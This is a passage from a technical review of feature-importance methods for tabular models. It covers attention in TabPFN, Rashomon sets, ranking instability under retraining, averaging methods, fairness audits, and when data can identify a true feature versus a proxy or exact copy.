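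The experiment used only synthetic data, and its heat maps average attention over rows and heads, which could hide a head that focuses on one feature. The 512-column tables also slightly exceed the 500 columns TabPFN v2 was designed for. The most important limitation is that Hu and Ghelichi observed attention without changing it. They describe proxies as alternative routes to the same signal, but observation alone can't show which route a prediction took.

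### Does attention show what a model uses?

Attention weights may be a poor measure of importance. In the last step of the attention calculation, the outcome's token receives aⱼvⱼ from feature j, so a large weight has little effect if the value vector vⱼ is small. The weights can also be ambiguous when features are copies. If the tokens of Z and C have the same value vector v, together they contribute (a_Z + a_C)v, which depends only on the sum of the two weights. A model that gives Z all of this attention therefore makes the same prediction as one that gives it all to C. The same ambiguity arises in a linear model with two copies of a feature.

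Mixing between tokens further weakens the link between attention and importance. After a few layers of attention between features, the token in Z's position can contain information about W, and a noise column's token can contain information about Z. In a late layer, the token that receives attention may therefore no longer represent its original column.

#### The earlier dispute in language processing

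Researchers argued about the same question for text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models that apply attention to the outputs of a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word. On a set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based importance score was 0.37. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model whose words did not exchange information before the attention step. This fits the idea that mixing information across positions weakens the link between a position and its original input.

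Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention patterns that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original model attended mainly to the word "waste", but an alternative pattern that attended to "was" gave the same prediction. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so highlighting either one would mislead a reader.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had not found an alternative model, because Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text without training a network that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one. This applies well to copies, since "the model used Z" and "the model used C" can each describe a way to reach the same prediction.

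"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes a simple check: force attention to be uniform and see whether performance suffers. On a task of sorting news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned attention could explain little there. On hospital notes about diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.753 with weights from the original model, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently, and 0.404 with uniform weights. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

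A year later, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the premise of the debate. It argued that researchers who want to know how much each input matters to a prediction should use input saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose.

#### Interventions on tabular transformers

Biloš and colleagues applied the uniform-attention test to tabular models on 49 classification datasets. They found that TabPFN v2 behaves as if it classifies each new row by a vote among the training rows, weighted by attention in the tenth of its 12 layers. When they made that attention uniform, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class. In TabICLv2, removing any one of the 12 main layers lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, but making attention uniform in all of them lowered it by 29.

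These tests flatten attention between rows, not between features. They show that the models need attention to find similar training cases, but they don't show which columns make two cases similar. A test of whether attention measures feature importance would have to flatten the attention between features.

The study still raises a problem for Hu and Ghelichi's attention ratios, which they measured in the twelfth layer. For problems with two classes, like theirs, the probabilities from the vote in the tenth layer had an average correlation of 0.93 with the model's final ones. If that vote largely settles the prediction, any feature that influences the vote must do so in the tenth layer or earlier. Hu and Ghelichi may therefore have measured attention after most of the prediction was settled, although the later layers still refine some predictions.

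In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) intervened on attention between features in TabPFN 2.5. For the outcome ab + c, two heads in the first layer concentrated their attention equally strongly. Removing one had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, while removing the other had almost none. They conclude that concentrated attention does not by itself make a head necessary.

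However, removing one head can understate its importance, just as LOCO can understate a feature's, because another head may supply the same information. The experiments also cover only two synthetic datasets, and because version 2.5 puts up to three columns into a token, they don't measure the importance of individual features.

The most direct evidence comes from *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026). Li, Al Jorf and colleagues added a constant to selected attention scores in a trained TabPFN v2 before the softmax. A constant of 2 multiplies a selected feature's attention relative to unselected features by e², or about 7.4. In the softmax example, this would raise the two informative features' combined share of attention from 37% to 81%.

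Changing the attention from the outcome to the features affected predictions, while changing the attention among the features had almost no effect. A score like Kolberg and colleagues', which uses only the outcome's attention, is therefore better justified than one that averages attention from all tokens. Hu and Ghelichi's heat maps show both kinds of attention.

Li and colleagues directed attention to the features that a causal graph identified as relevant, which had only small effects on accuracy. On simulated data whose distribution changed between training and testing, this raised the AUC by 0.011, while using a random graph brought no gain. They also predicted how long patients stayed in hospital after surgery, using 87 candidate features. Directing attention to 34 of them raised the share of variance explained by 0.029, but when they chose the constant using only the training data,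 the gain shrank to 0.009 and was no longer statistically significant. In a second group of patients, the same approach reduced accuracy. Individual predictions can change even when accuracy stays nearly the same.

So the outcome's attention has some causal influence on what TabPFN predicts. But none of these experiments moved attention from a feature to its copy. If the two tokens contain the same information, dividing attention between them differently would not change the prediction.

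### Recovering known importances without attention

An analyst can also ignore the attention weights and treat the transformer like any other model, by giving it different columns and comparing its predictions. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen did this with TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, in simulations where they could calculate the true importances exactly. They compared both models with three boosted-tree libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and an elastic net.

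Each table contained four kinds of columns:

- Signals enter the formula for the outcome.
- Redundant columns form pairs with some of the signals, and the formula uses the average of each pair.
- Proxies correlate with other signals but do not enter the formula.
- Null columns are independent noise.

A table with 50 columns had ten signals, five redundant columns, five proxies and 30 nulls. Tables with ten columns had the same proportions. The outcome was one of four functions of the signals: a linear function, a sum of terms that are zero below a threshold, a sum of curved functions such as squares and sines, or a sum of products of two signals. The researchers also varied the number of training rows (200 or 1,000) and the correlation within pairs (0, 0.5 or 0.9). They simulated 50 datasets for each of the 48 resulting scenarios.

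They used a different estimator for each definition of importance. For marginal importance, they fitted a model to one column at a time, and for conditional importance, they used LOCO. For Shapley importance, they used SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a model's prediction error instead of a single prediction. The next table shows how often the top-ranked columns were correct when the number selected equalled the number of columns with positive true importance.

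| Importance | Outcome | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Curved | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.55 |
| Conditional | Curved | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | Products | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.37 |
| Shapley | Curved | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.49 |
| Shapley | Products | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.36 |

The foundation models have a clear advantage only for marginal importance, and part of that advantage may come from the study's design. The researchers tuned the boosted trees on all columns, then reused those settings, including the number of trees, for single-column models, which can easily overfit. When the outcome was a sum of products, every column had a true marginal importance of zero, yet the boosted trees' absolute scores added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the outcome's variance, compared with 0.07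 for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 for TabICLv2.

For conditional importance, the foundation models were no better than the boosted trees at selecting the right columns, but they estimated the importance values more accurately. Proxies and null columns should score zero on this measure. When the outcome involved products, TabPFN-3 gave these columns 21% of the total score and TabICLv2 gave them 22%, compared with 29% to 36% for the boosted trees. When the outcome was linear, the foundation models gave them about 6%, and the boosted trees 14% to 17%.

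Because correlated proxies have positive true Shapley importance, a score of 0.96 for the Shapley estimates means that they reproduce the correct sharing of credit, not that they separate signals from proxies. The researchers also gave SAGE the true joint distribution of the features, an advantage it would lack in practice. They ran it only on tables with ten columns because of the computation it requires.

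On conditional importance, the foundation models did clearly worse than the boosted trees in the scenario with products, 1,000 rows, 50 columns and a correlation of 0.9. TabPFN-3 selected 67% of the right columns and TabICLv2 selected 57%, while the boosted trees averaged 75%.

This scenario is hard because ten of the fifteen columns whose true conditional importance is positive have only a small effect. These ten belong to redundant pairs, and removing one raises the error by less than 0.05, or 0.8% of the outcome's variance. The other five are signals with a proxy, and removing one raises the error by about 0.19, or 3% of the variance. A method that found these five signals and chose its other ten columns at random would get 48% of its fifteen columns right on average. TabICLv2 gets 57% right, which is only slightly better.

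Small importances can't be the whole explanation, because the importances in redundant pairs are just as small for linear outcomes, where selection was much more accurate. The models also predict products less well. Averaged over all scenarios with products, the avoidable part of the error was 22% of the outcome's variance for TabPFN-3 and 27% for TabICLv2, compared with about 2% for linear outcomes. Changes of less than 1% are hard to detect against errors of that size. But better predictions don't guarantee a better ranking, since the boosted trees predicted products even less accurately, with avoidable errors of 40% to 55%, and still selected more of the right columns in this scenario.

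Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used only noisy proxies that are linearly related to their signals, so they did not test the nonlinear proxies that drew attention away from the true signal in Hu and Ghelichi's experiment. Exact copies would be a harder case still, because for a linear outcome the conditional importance of each column in a redundant pair is (1 − ρ²)/4, where ρ is the correlation between the columns. This importance is 0.0475 at ρ = 0.9 and falls to zero as ρ approaches 1.

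## Why retrained models rank the same features differently

Retraining a model with a new random seed can change its feature importance ranking without changing its accuracy. Copies of a feature make this more likely. A decision tree can use Z or C = Z³ equally well, so chance can determine which one it relies on.

### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen kind whose error is within a tolerance ε of the lowest achievable error. Leo Breiman borrowed the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

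Without C, a model aZ + W exceeds the minimum squared error by (1 − a)², so with ε = 0.01, a must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. With C in the table, the model aZ + b∛C + W exceeds the minimum by (1 − a − b)², so only a + b must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The set is now unbounded and includes, for example, 100Z − 99∛C + W. Even if negative weights are ruled out, Z can have any weight from 0 to 1.1.

A noisy proxy enlarges the Rashomon set much less. If a linear model moves a weight of t from Z to Q, its error rises by 2(1 − ρ)t². Among models that give Z and Q equal weights, the lowest error is (1 − ρ)/2 above the minimum, which is 0.05 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.005 at ρ = 0.99. With ε = 0.01, Q can therefore match Z's weight at ρ = 0.99 but not at ρ = 0.9. The same formula applies to a standardized Z³ in a linear model. Its correlation with Z is 0.775, so equal weights add 0.11 to the error. Z³ therefore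 enlarges the set without limit only if the models can take cube roots or, like trees, use only the order of the values.

Some tolerance is unavoidable with finite data. Estimating two coefficients from 200 rows with a noise variance of 1 raises the error by about 0.01 on average, so models fitted to different samples will fall in different parts of the set.

### An impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can have all of the following properties when good models disagree:

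- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model.
- A ranking is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes what the paper calls the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first more importance and another gives the second more.

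1. Let model f rely more on Z and model f′ rely more on C.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them on top. Suppose it is Z.
3. A stable ranking then puts Z above C for f′ as well.
4. A ranking that is faithful to f′ must put C above Z, which is a contradiction. The same argument with f works if C is on top.

This result nearly restates its assumption. When Caraker and colleagues compare it with Arrow's theorem on voting, they concede that one fixed ranking obviously can't agree with models that disagree with each other. The important question is when the assumption holds.

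The paper derives its theorem from symmetry. Suppose that swapping two columns leaves the joint distribution of features and outcome unchanged, and that the model class contains the swapped version of every model. The swapped version has the same error, but the importances of the two features are exchanged. If the training algorithm also treats the columns alike and the importances never tie, each ranking has probability one half. The paper acknowledges that its argument against ties is informal. Exact conditional Shapley values are a counterexample, because they give exact copies of a feature equal credit in every model. The paper extends the theorem to conditional Shapley values, but the extension also assumes a model in which the two credits differ, and no such model exists for exact copies.

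The proof assistant Lean has checked 305 theorems and lemmas from the paper, which together use 16 axioms. The impossibility result uses none of these axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property, but the quantitative results need more assumptions. The ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) for boosting rests on assumed split counts. The result that averaging over a balanced set of models gives symmetric features exactly equal importance also assumes that importance is the same fixed multiple of the number of splits in every model. Across 50 boosted models of the breast cancer data, the standard deviation of that multiple was 35% of its mean for trees with one split and 66% for trees of depth 6.

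Lean exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms, but the paper still contains at least one false statement. It gives the expected rank correlation between a fixed order of m features and a random order as −1/(m − 1). For two features, this formula gives −1, but a random order matches the fixed order half the time, so the correct value is 0.

### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the breast cancer data and ranked the 30 features by their mean absolute SHAP values. The flip rate of two features is how often retrained models disagree about which ranks higher. It peaks at about 50%, when each order is equally common. In the table, "worst" is the dataset's name for the average of the three largest values in an image.

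| Feature pair | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

The features in the top pair are nonlinear proxies for each other in real data, because the area of a round nucleus is proportional to the square of its perimeter.

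Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 had a flip rate above 10%, partly because the evaluation gave each model its own split into training and test rows. When the researchers fixed the split and changed only the seed, 102 pairs were still above 10%. The seed affects an XGBoost model only if the software samples rows or columns. Training on different rows also caused flips, with 45 pairs flipping more than 10% of the time when the researchers fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows.

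Neural networks were less stable, with 380 unstable pairs. Their Shapley values are estimated from random samples, and this sampling could have caused the flips. To check, the researchers recomputed the values for a single network 20 times with different samples, and only 47 pairs were unstable. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks.

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets from the OpenML CC-18 benchmark collection and scikit-learn. For each dataset, they did the following:

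1. They listed all pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. At least one such pair existed in 71 datasets.
2. They trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds. Each had 50 trees of depth 4, and each tree used a random 80% of the rows and columns.
3. They computed mean absolute SHAP values on the same 500 rows for every model.
4. They called the dataset unstable if, for any correlated pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order.

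By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among larger ones.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models detect a pair with a true disagreement rate of 10% only 32% of the time. That is correct for a single pair, but a dataset is counted as unstable if even one of its pairs exceeds the threshold. A pair with a true rate of 5%, which should be counted as stable, has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck. With ten such pairs, the chance that at least one exceeds it would be 54% if the pairs were independent. This may explain part of the jump between small and large datasets. The survey also counts a flip between two negligible features the same as a flip at the top of the ranking. On the other hand, it misses proxies that linear correlation can't detect, such as Z². The survey shows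 that unstable pairs are common, but not that 68% of datasets have an unreliable list of top features.

### Which proxies are interchangeable

Correlated features keep the same order across retrained models if one of them is clearly more useful. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of features in a dataset of 32,581 Lending Club loans, although age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age was about three times as important, so it ranked higher in every model. This contradicts their claim that a stable ranking is impossible whenever two features share any mutual information.

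How large the difference must be is unclear. In simulations with two features at ρ = 0.9 whose coefficients differed by 0.2, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

Many nonlinear proxies are also far from interchangeable with the original. With enough data, unpenalized linear regression will still rank Z above Z³ in the running example each time it is retrained. A tree will likewise still rank X² above X when the outcome is X² and X is spread evenly around zero.

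Even exact copies can keep the same order across retrainings if the software favours one of them. Suppose a boosting library breaks ties by choosing the earlier column, Z comes before C, and each tree is trained on a random 80% of many columns. Z is then available to 80% of the trees, while C is the only available copy in about 16%. Z will rank above C after almost every retraining, but moving C ahead of Z would reverse the order. A ranking that survives retraining may therefore reflect only the order of the columns.

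### Correlated inputs in neural networks

Nobody knows the true importances in the breast cancer data, so the flips can't show which models are closer to the truth. *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses a test in which the truth is known. The inputs are synthetic maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells. The outcome is the sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so the correct attribution for a cell is the value of its function.

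They made nine versions of the data, each with stronger correlations between cells than the last, and drew samples of four sizes from each, ranging from 1,000 to a million maps. For each version and sample size, they trained ten networks that differed only in their starting weights, for a total of 360. They then compared attributions from SHAP and a gradient-based method with the correct ones.

With 1,000 maps, stronger correlation did not lower the attributions' average agreement with the truth and at first raised it, probably because smoother maps made the prediction problem easier. But agreement became much more variable, with some attribution maps close to the truth and others far from it. In separate tests, the attributions matched each network's own behaviour almost as well as before. Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions, and that the attribution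 methods still described those functions about equally well.

With a million maps, the networks came close to the true function at every level of correlation, and the variation nearly disappeared. This was possible because no cell was an exact copy of another. More data would not help a network choose between Z and Z³.

Attributions that agreed across the ten networks also tended to match the truth. Krell and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between retrained networks as a warning sign when the truth is unknown. Disagreement is a good reason for caution, but agreement is weaker evidence that the attributions are correct. If training consistently favours a proxy because it is simpler or has a larger scale, the networks' attributions will all favour the wrong feature.

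They also computed attributions for square blocks of neighbouring cells, both by treating each block as a single feature and by summing the attributions of its cells. Block attributions agreed with the truth substantially better than single-cell attributions did, as one would expect if the networks relied on different cells within the same neighbourhood.

### Averaging over retrained models

Since one model's ranking can be an accident of training, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging over many. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), works as follows:

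1. Train M models independently with different seeds.
2. Compute every feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model.
3. Average these values over the models.
4. For each pair of features, divide the average difference by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96 in absolute value, report a tie.

The method gives up completeness to gain stability. The number of models it needs depends on how the average difference between two features, Δ, compares with the standard deviation σ of that difference from one model to the next. The average over M models has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so it puts the features in the wrong order with a probability of about Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this to be at most 5%, Δ√M/σ must be at least 1.645, which gives

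M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ².

The paper recommends averaging at least 25 models and says that this brings flip rates below 1%. By its own formula, 25 models are enough for a 5% error rate only if Δ is at least a third of σ. On synthetic data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. For worst perimeter and worst area, where Δ/σ is about 0.15, the flip rate was still 30% with 25 models, and the formula requires about 120 models for a 5% error rate. The paper reports a flip rate of zero with 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 models in total. If each average used all 50, the averages were identical and the flip rate had to be zero. The formula gives a 14% chance that an average of 50 models ranks the two features in the wrong order.

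For features with exactly equal average importance, Δ is zero and no number of models settles the order. The analyst then depends on the test in step 4, which may show a tie only because M is too small to detect a difference. The test can also show a difference between features that are truly equal. This would happen about 12% of the time in the preliminary five-model check that the paper suggests, because five values give a poor estimate of σ.

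In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues use a version that also varies the training settings and limits each tree to between 10% and 50% of the columns. This weakens the first-mover advantage but does not remove it.

Averaging removes only the variation in a ranking between training runs. The unstandardized lasso uses C and ignores Z over a wide range of penalties, so the average of 25 models would still rank C first. The average also describes what a training procedure tends to produce, whereas a bank judges its customers with one particular model. If that model uses only debt-to-income ratio, an explanation that ranks income and debt-to-income ratio equally is wrong about that model.

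### Ranges and distributions over good models

Retraining produces only the models in the Rashomon set that the training algorithm tends to reach. Model class reliance, which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici introduced in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2019), covers the whole set. It is the range from the lowest to the highest permutation importance that a feature has across all models whose error is within the tolerance.

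The next table gives these ranges for models that are weighted sums of Z, W and one added column, with non-negative weights and ε = 0.01. The models can take the cube root of C.

| Added column | Z | Added column | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8–2.2 | – | 1.8–2.2 |
| Q with ρ = 0.9 | 1.2–2.2 | 0–0.1 | 1.8–2.2 |
| C = Z³ | 0–2.2 | 0–2.2 | 1.8–2.2 |

If the low end of the range is well above zero, every good model relies on the feature, as all of them do on W. If the low end is zero, some good model can do without the feature, which a LOCO score below ε would also show. The high end, unlike LOCO, distinguishes C, which can carry the whole signal, from a column of pure noise, which no good model relies on much. Shuffling Z and C together gives a range of 1.8 to 2.2, so every good model needs at least one of them.

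The ranges also show which comparisons hold across all good models. Every good model in the second row ranks Z above Q, but the order of Z and C varies among those in the third row. Laberge and colleagues (2023) observed that keeping only the rankings shared by all good models generally gives just a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

A range of importance values doesn't show whether the extreme models are typical or rare. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), by Donnelly and colleagues, therefore records how importance is distributed over the whole Rashomon set. It resamples the rows many times, finds the good models for each sample, computes a feature's importance in each model, and averages the resulting distributions. Resampling also addresses the instability that arises because the Rashomon set changes with the data.

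However, averaging importance over a distribution of models can reintroduce credit splitting. Suppose the table has m copies of Z, including Z itself, and the good models divide a total weight of 1 among them in every possible way, with all divisions equally common. The average permutation importance of each copy is then 4/(m(m + 1)), which is 0.67 for two copies and 0.04 for ten. The maximum stays at 2 for any number of copies, so the top of the distribution is a better guide than the mean to whether a feature could carry a signal.

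### Audits for discrimination

US law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused, so unstable rankings have legal consequences in lending. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model.

The paper also argues that an audit for discrimination based on SHAP is a coin flip. Its theorem covers an audit that checks whether a proxy for a protected attribute, such as a postcode, ranks above a correlated feature of similar importance, such as income. Over repeated training runs, each order is about equally likely. But an auditor usually examines one deployed model, and two auditors who compute exact interventional Shapley values for the same model and the same reference data will get the same answer.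 They just can't draw a general conclusion about the lender's training procedure from that one model.

Deliberate changes to the columns threaten an audit more directly. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, using census data on 46,144 people in Virginia. When they grouped ages into intervals, a routine step in preparing data, and retrained the model, the rank of age changed by up to 20 places for some people. In another test, they kept the model fixed and changed only the ages passed to the explanation software. For one person, age fell from first place to fifth, and its SHAP value fell from 0.99 to 0.37.

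The two tests support different conclusions. A model trained on coarse age groups has less information about age, so a lower score may correctly reflect less reliance on age. When the model stays fixed, its reliance on age doesn't change, and the lower score comes from explaining altered inputs. These explanations can look sound because Hwang and colleagues judge them by whether the SHAP values still add up to the original decision. With only two age groups, at least 88% of the explanations met that standard.

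Regrouping a feature's categories can also lower its measured importance. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, merging White and Black respondents into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. Software also often replaces race with a separate yes-or-no column for each category, which divides the credit among them. Hwang and colleagues add up the SHAP values of these columns to get a total for race. That works when the auditor knows which columns belong together, but a postcode or a shopping history isn't labeled as a proxy for race.

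An auditor can avoid the attribution problem by comparing predictions between groups. Raskutti and colleagues describe fairness criteria as different definitions of what it means for a protected attribute to be irrelevant. One definition requires that the model not depend on the attribute's column, and a lender can satisfy it by deleting the column and keeping the proxies. Demographic parity instead requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, whichever columns produced them. Suppose ten columns each encode the attribute, and the model uses all ten equally to subtract one point from one group's scores. Each column accounts for only a tenth of a point and may rank near the bottom, but together they lower the group's average score by a full point. Comparing the groups' scores can reveal such a gap, but it can't show whether the gap comes from the attribute itself or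 from other differences between the groups.

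## When data can show which feature is the true one

Retraining can show that a model's choice between two features is arbitrary, but not which one generates the outcome. Ordinary data can distinguish the true feature from a proxy that has lost information relevant to the outcome, if the recorded values are accurate, but no amount of it can distinguish the true feature from an exact copy.

### Exact copies

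Let C = h(Z), where h is any function with an inverse h⁻¹, such as the cube. Take any model f(Z, W) and define

g(C, W) = f(h⁻¹(C), W).

Since h⁻¹(C) equals Z on every row, f and g make identical predictions and have the same error under any measure. We can also substitute h(Z) for C, so neither column allows better predictions than the other.

The same argument applies to the process that generates the data. Suppose that Y = Z + W + noise in one world and Y = ∛C + W + noise in another, and that C = Z³ in both. Any given dataset is then as likely in one world as in the other. An importance score, a hypothesis test or a neural network therefore has the same distribution of results in both, and collecting more rows doesn't help identify the true feature.

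An analyst may still prefer Z because Z + W is simpler than ∛C + W, but that preference is an assumption. A tabular foundation model pretrained on simulated causal tables may also favour one column, but that bias comes from the simulations.

If C is only a calculated column in a table, the two formulas describe one process in different units, much as a sphere's radius and volume both describe its size. Which column is the true one matters in practice only if something could change one quantity without changing the other.

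### Proxies that lose information

The noisy proxy Q, which has a correlation of ρ with Z, is easier to tell apart from Z:

1. Given Z and W, Q adds nothing, because the rest of Q is noise that is unrelated to the outcome.
2. Given Q and W, Z still adds 1 − ρ², or 0.19 at ρ = 0.9, because Q does not determine it.

The informative feature is the one that still adds something when the other is available. This test would identify Q if the outcome were Q + W + noise, because Q would add 1 − ρ² beyond Z and Z would add nothing beyond Q. It also works with interactions. For the outcome ZW + noise, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give conditional importances of 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. Conditional independence tests and knockoffs use the same asymmetry.

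A closer proxy requires more data. If the noise has variance 1, a linear regression needs about 40 rows to have an 80% chance of detecting Z's contribution at ρ = 0.9. It needs about 400 rows at ρ = 0.99 and 4,000 at ρ = 0.999.

The lost information must also matter for the outcome. If Y = Z² + W + noise, the sign of Z, which Z² loses, is irrelevant, so neither Z nor Z² adds information about Y once the other is known. The test can never favour a column computed from Z alone over Z, because Z determines that column.

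### How measurement error defeats the test

So far, the table has contained Z itself. Suppose instead that it contains Z plus an error with variance 0.5, and that the proxy is Z plus an independent error with variance 0.1. For example, Z could be people's income, the table could contain the income they report in a survey, and the proxy could be their spending according to bank records.

The best prediction of Z weights each column in proportion to one over its error variance, which is 2 for the recorded Z and 10 for the proxy. The variance of Z adds 1, for a total of 13. The weights are 2/13, or 0.15, for the recorded Z and 10/13, or 0.77, for the proxy.

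| Columns available | Remaining variance of Z |
|---|---|
| Both | 1/13 = 0.077 |
| Proxy only | 1/11 = 0.091 |
| Recorded Z only | 1/3 = 0.333 |

Deleting the recorded Z raises the error by 0.014, and deleting the proxy raises it by 0.256. Both columns have conditional importance, but the proxy has about 18 times as much. This ranking is useful for predicting the outcome, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether income or spending drives it.

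When the true feature Z is measured with error, more data makes a proxy Q more likely to appear to have its own effect. Even if the error variance is only 0.01, a proxy with ρ = 0.9 adds about 0.0004 to the explained variance. With about 20,000 rows, that contribution would have an 80% chance of being statistically significant in a regression.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Across 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33, because just 40% of the variance in the ratings reflected the true temperature. In 10,000 repetitions with such ratings, ice cream sales appeared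 to contribute independently 92% of the time.

In another of their calculations, with 30,000 observations and weaker correlations, the false positive rate was 76% when 40% of the variance in both predictors was genuine, and still 25% when 80% was genuine.

Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false positives are most common when measurements are moderately reliable, which would mean that slightly better measurement could produce more of them. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, trace this pattern to the assumption that both predictors are equally reliable. If the predictor of interest has no measurement error, the false association falls steadily as the control variable Z becomes more reliable, so recording Z more accurately does help.

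Structural equation models, which treat a true quantity and its measurements as separate variables, can correct for measurement error. But they need repeated measurements or an outside estimate of reliability, and Westfall and Yarkoni find that these models often require surprisingly large samples.

### Relevance and Markov boundaries

Research on feature selection has its own vocabulary for redundancy:

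- A strongly relevant feature adds information about the outcome even when all other features are available.
- A weakly relevant feature adds nothing to all the others together, but adds something to a smaller set.
- An irrelevant feature adds nothing to any set.

In the running example, W is strongly relevant, while Z and C are weakly relevant. If Q replaces C, Z becomes strongly relevant and Q is weakly relevant. A weakly relevant feature can therefore be either a true feature that has a copy or only a proxy.

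Once the features in a Markov blanket are known, the other features add no information about the target. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket with no unnecessary features. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains that the strongly relevant features are exactly those that belong to every boundary. The running example has two boundaries, {Z, W} and {C, W}, so only W is strongly relevant. If the table instead contains Z, W and their product ZW, any two of the three columns form a boundary, so no feature is strongly relevant.

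*A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) proves that the boundary consists of exactly the strongly relevant features if the data are faithful to a causal graph. Faithfulness means that every statistical independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph. Exact copies violate this assumption, so the proof does not cover tables that contain them. For example, if Z causes both Y and C, the graph allows Z to add information about Y given C and W, but Z adds none when C = Z³.

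#### How common ties are

*Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) argues that ties between small boundaries should be very rare in compositional data, where the columns are shares that add up to one. Suppose the outcome depends on the sum of the first two of four shares. That sum equals one minus the sum of the other two, so either pair is a boundary. But if the second share has a weight of 0.999 instead of 1, the last two shares are no longer a boundary. A tie between Z and Z³ is more robust, because each determines the other whatever the weights.

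Ties can also arise without exact copies. Suppose the outcome depends only on the sign of Z, and another column V has the same sign as Z but an independent size. Neither column determines the other, but each contains everything relevant to the outcome. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, construct a similar example with genes. Two Markov boundaries remain even with unlimited data, but one contains a gene that only shares a cause with the disease instead of the gene that causes it.

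They search for all boundaries by repeatedly deleting some of the genes already found and looking for an equally predictive set among the rest. On simulated data that resembled real gene measurements, the number of equally predictive sets fell as the sample size grew, but it stayed between 160 and 644 from 4,500 to 30,000 samples. They interpret the remaining sets as a permanent feature of the biology, but some could differ in predictive power by too little for 30,000 samples to reveal.

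#### Why tied features have no well-defined strength

In *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects* (2017), Wang and Wang prove that there is a single boundary only if the strongly relevant features are sufficient by themselves. They also prove that if a feature belongs to some boundaries but not all, no measure of its causal strength can meet four conditions:

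- The distribution of the data determines the strength.
- A feature outside a unique boundary has a strength of zero.
- A feature inside a unique boundary is at least as strong as the information it adds to the boundary's other members.
- Small changes in the distribution cause only small changes in strength.

Replacing a tiny fraction of C's values with random numbers makes {Z, W} the only boundary, and Z must then have a strength of at least 0.5 bits if the noise has variance 1. Putting the random numbers into Z instead makes {C, W} the only boundary, and Z must then have a strength of zero. Both altered tables can be arbitrarily close to the original, so the strength of Z in the original would have to be close both to zero and to a value of at least 0.5 bits.

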